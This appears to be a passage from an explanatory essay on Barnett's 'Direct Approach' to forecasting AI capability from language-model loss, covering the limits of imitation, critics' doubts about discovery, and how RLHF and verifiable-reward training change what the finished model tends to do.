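Language models learn by predicting human text, yet even small ones predict web text better than people do, and larger ones have continued to improve. The floor therefore can't lie at human performance, where Barnett assumed it was in 2021. A reader asked him why approaching the floor should indicate human-level reasoning when people predict tokens so badly. Barnett answered that the new method has almost nothing to do with how well people predict, and depends on whether they can recognise a model's writing.

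The claim is more defensible if it is about the model's output. A perfect predictor continues a text as its likely author would, mistakes included, so after an ordinary prompt it should produce ordinary human work, even though it could encode far more knowledge than the author had. This version doesn't require people to be good predictors, but it limits only the model's output after such prompts. The limit does not apply in the same way if the model combines facts that no single author knew, as in Janus's account, or if the prompt makes an exceptional author likely.

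Critics of the Direct Approach also questioned whether a model that imitates text well can make discoveries. One argued that an important new paper goes beyond all earlier ones, so a model could imitate existing papers very well and only restate what is known. Another thought that the loss does not separate recalling knowledge from working out something new, and proposed testing whether a model given only the information Newton had could find equivalent laws of motion. Barnett replied with the example of GPT-3.5's poetry, which shows that models can produce new text but not that they can make such discoveries.

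The limit of imitation, whatever it is, does not bound most of the models people use, because they receive further training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists RLHF and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards among the important changes that do not count as gains in efficiency. In the second method, a program checks the model's answers, for example to mathematics problems. A correct proof earns the reward even if no person would have written it, so this training can take a model past human work where the answers can be checked.

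Further training also weakens the case that a deployed model will behave like a neutral predictor. Trying to steer fixed text can't improve a model's predictions, but in reinforcement learning the model's own output determines the reward, so training reinforces steering towards a result. We can then infer little about what the finished model will try to do from how close the base model was to the floor.
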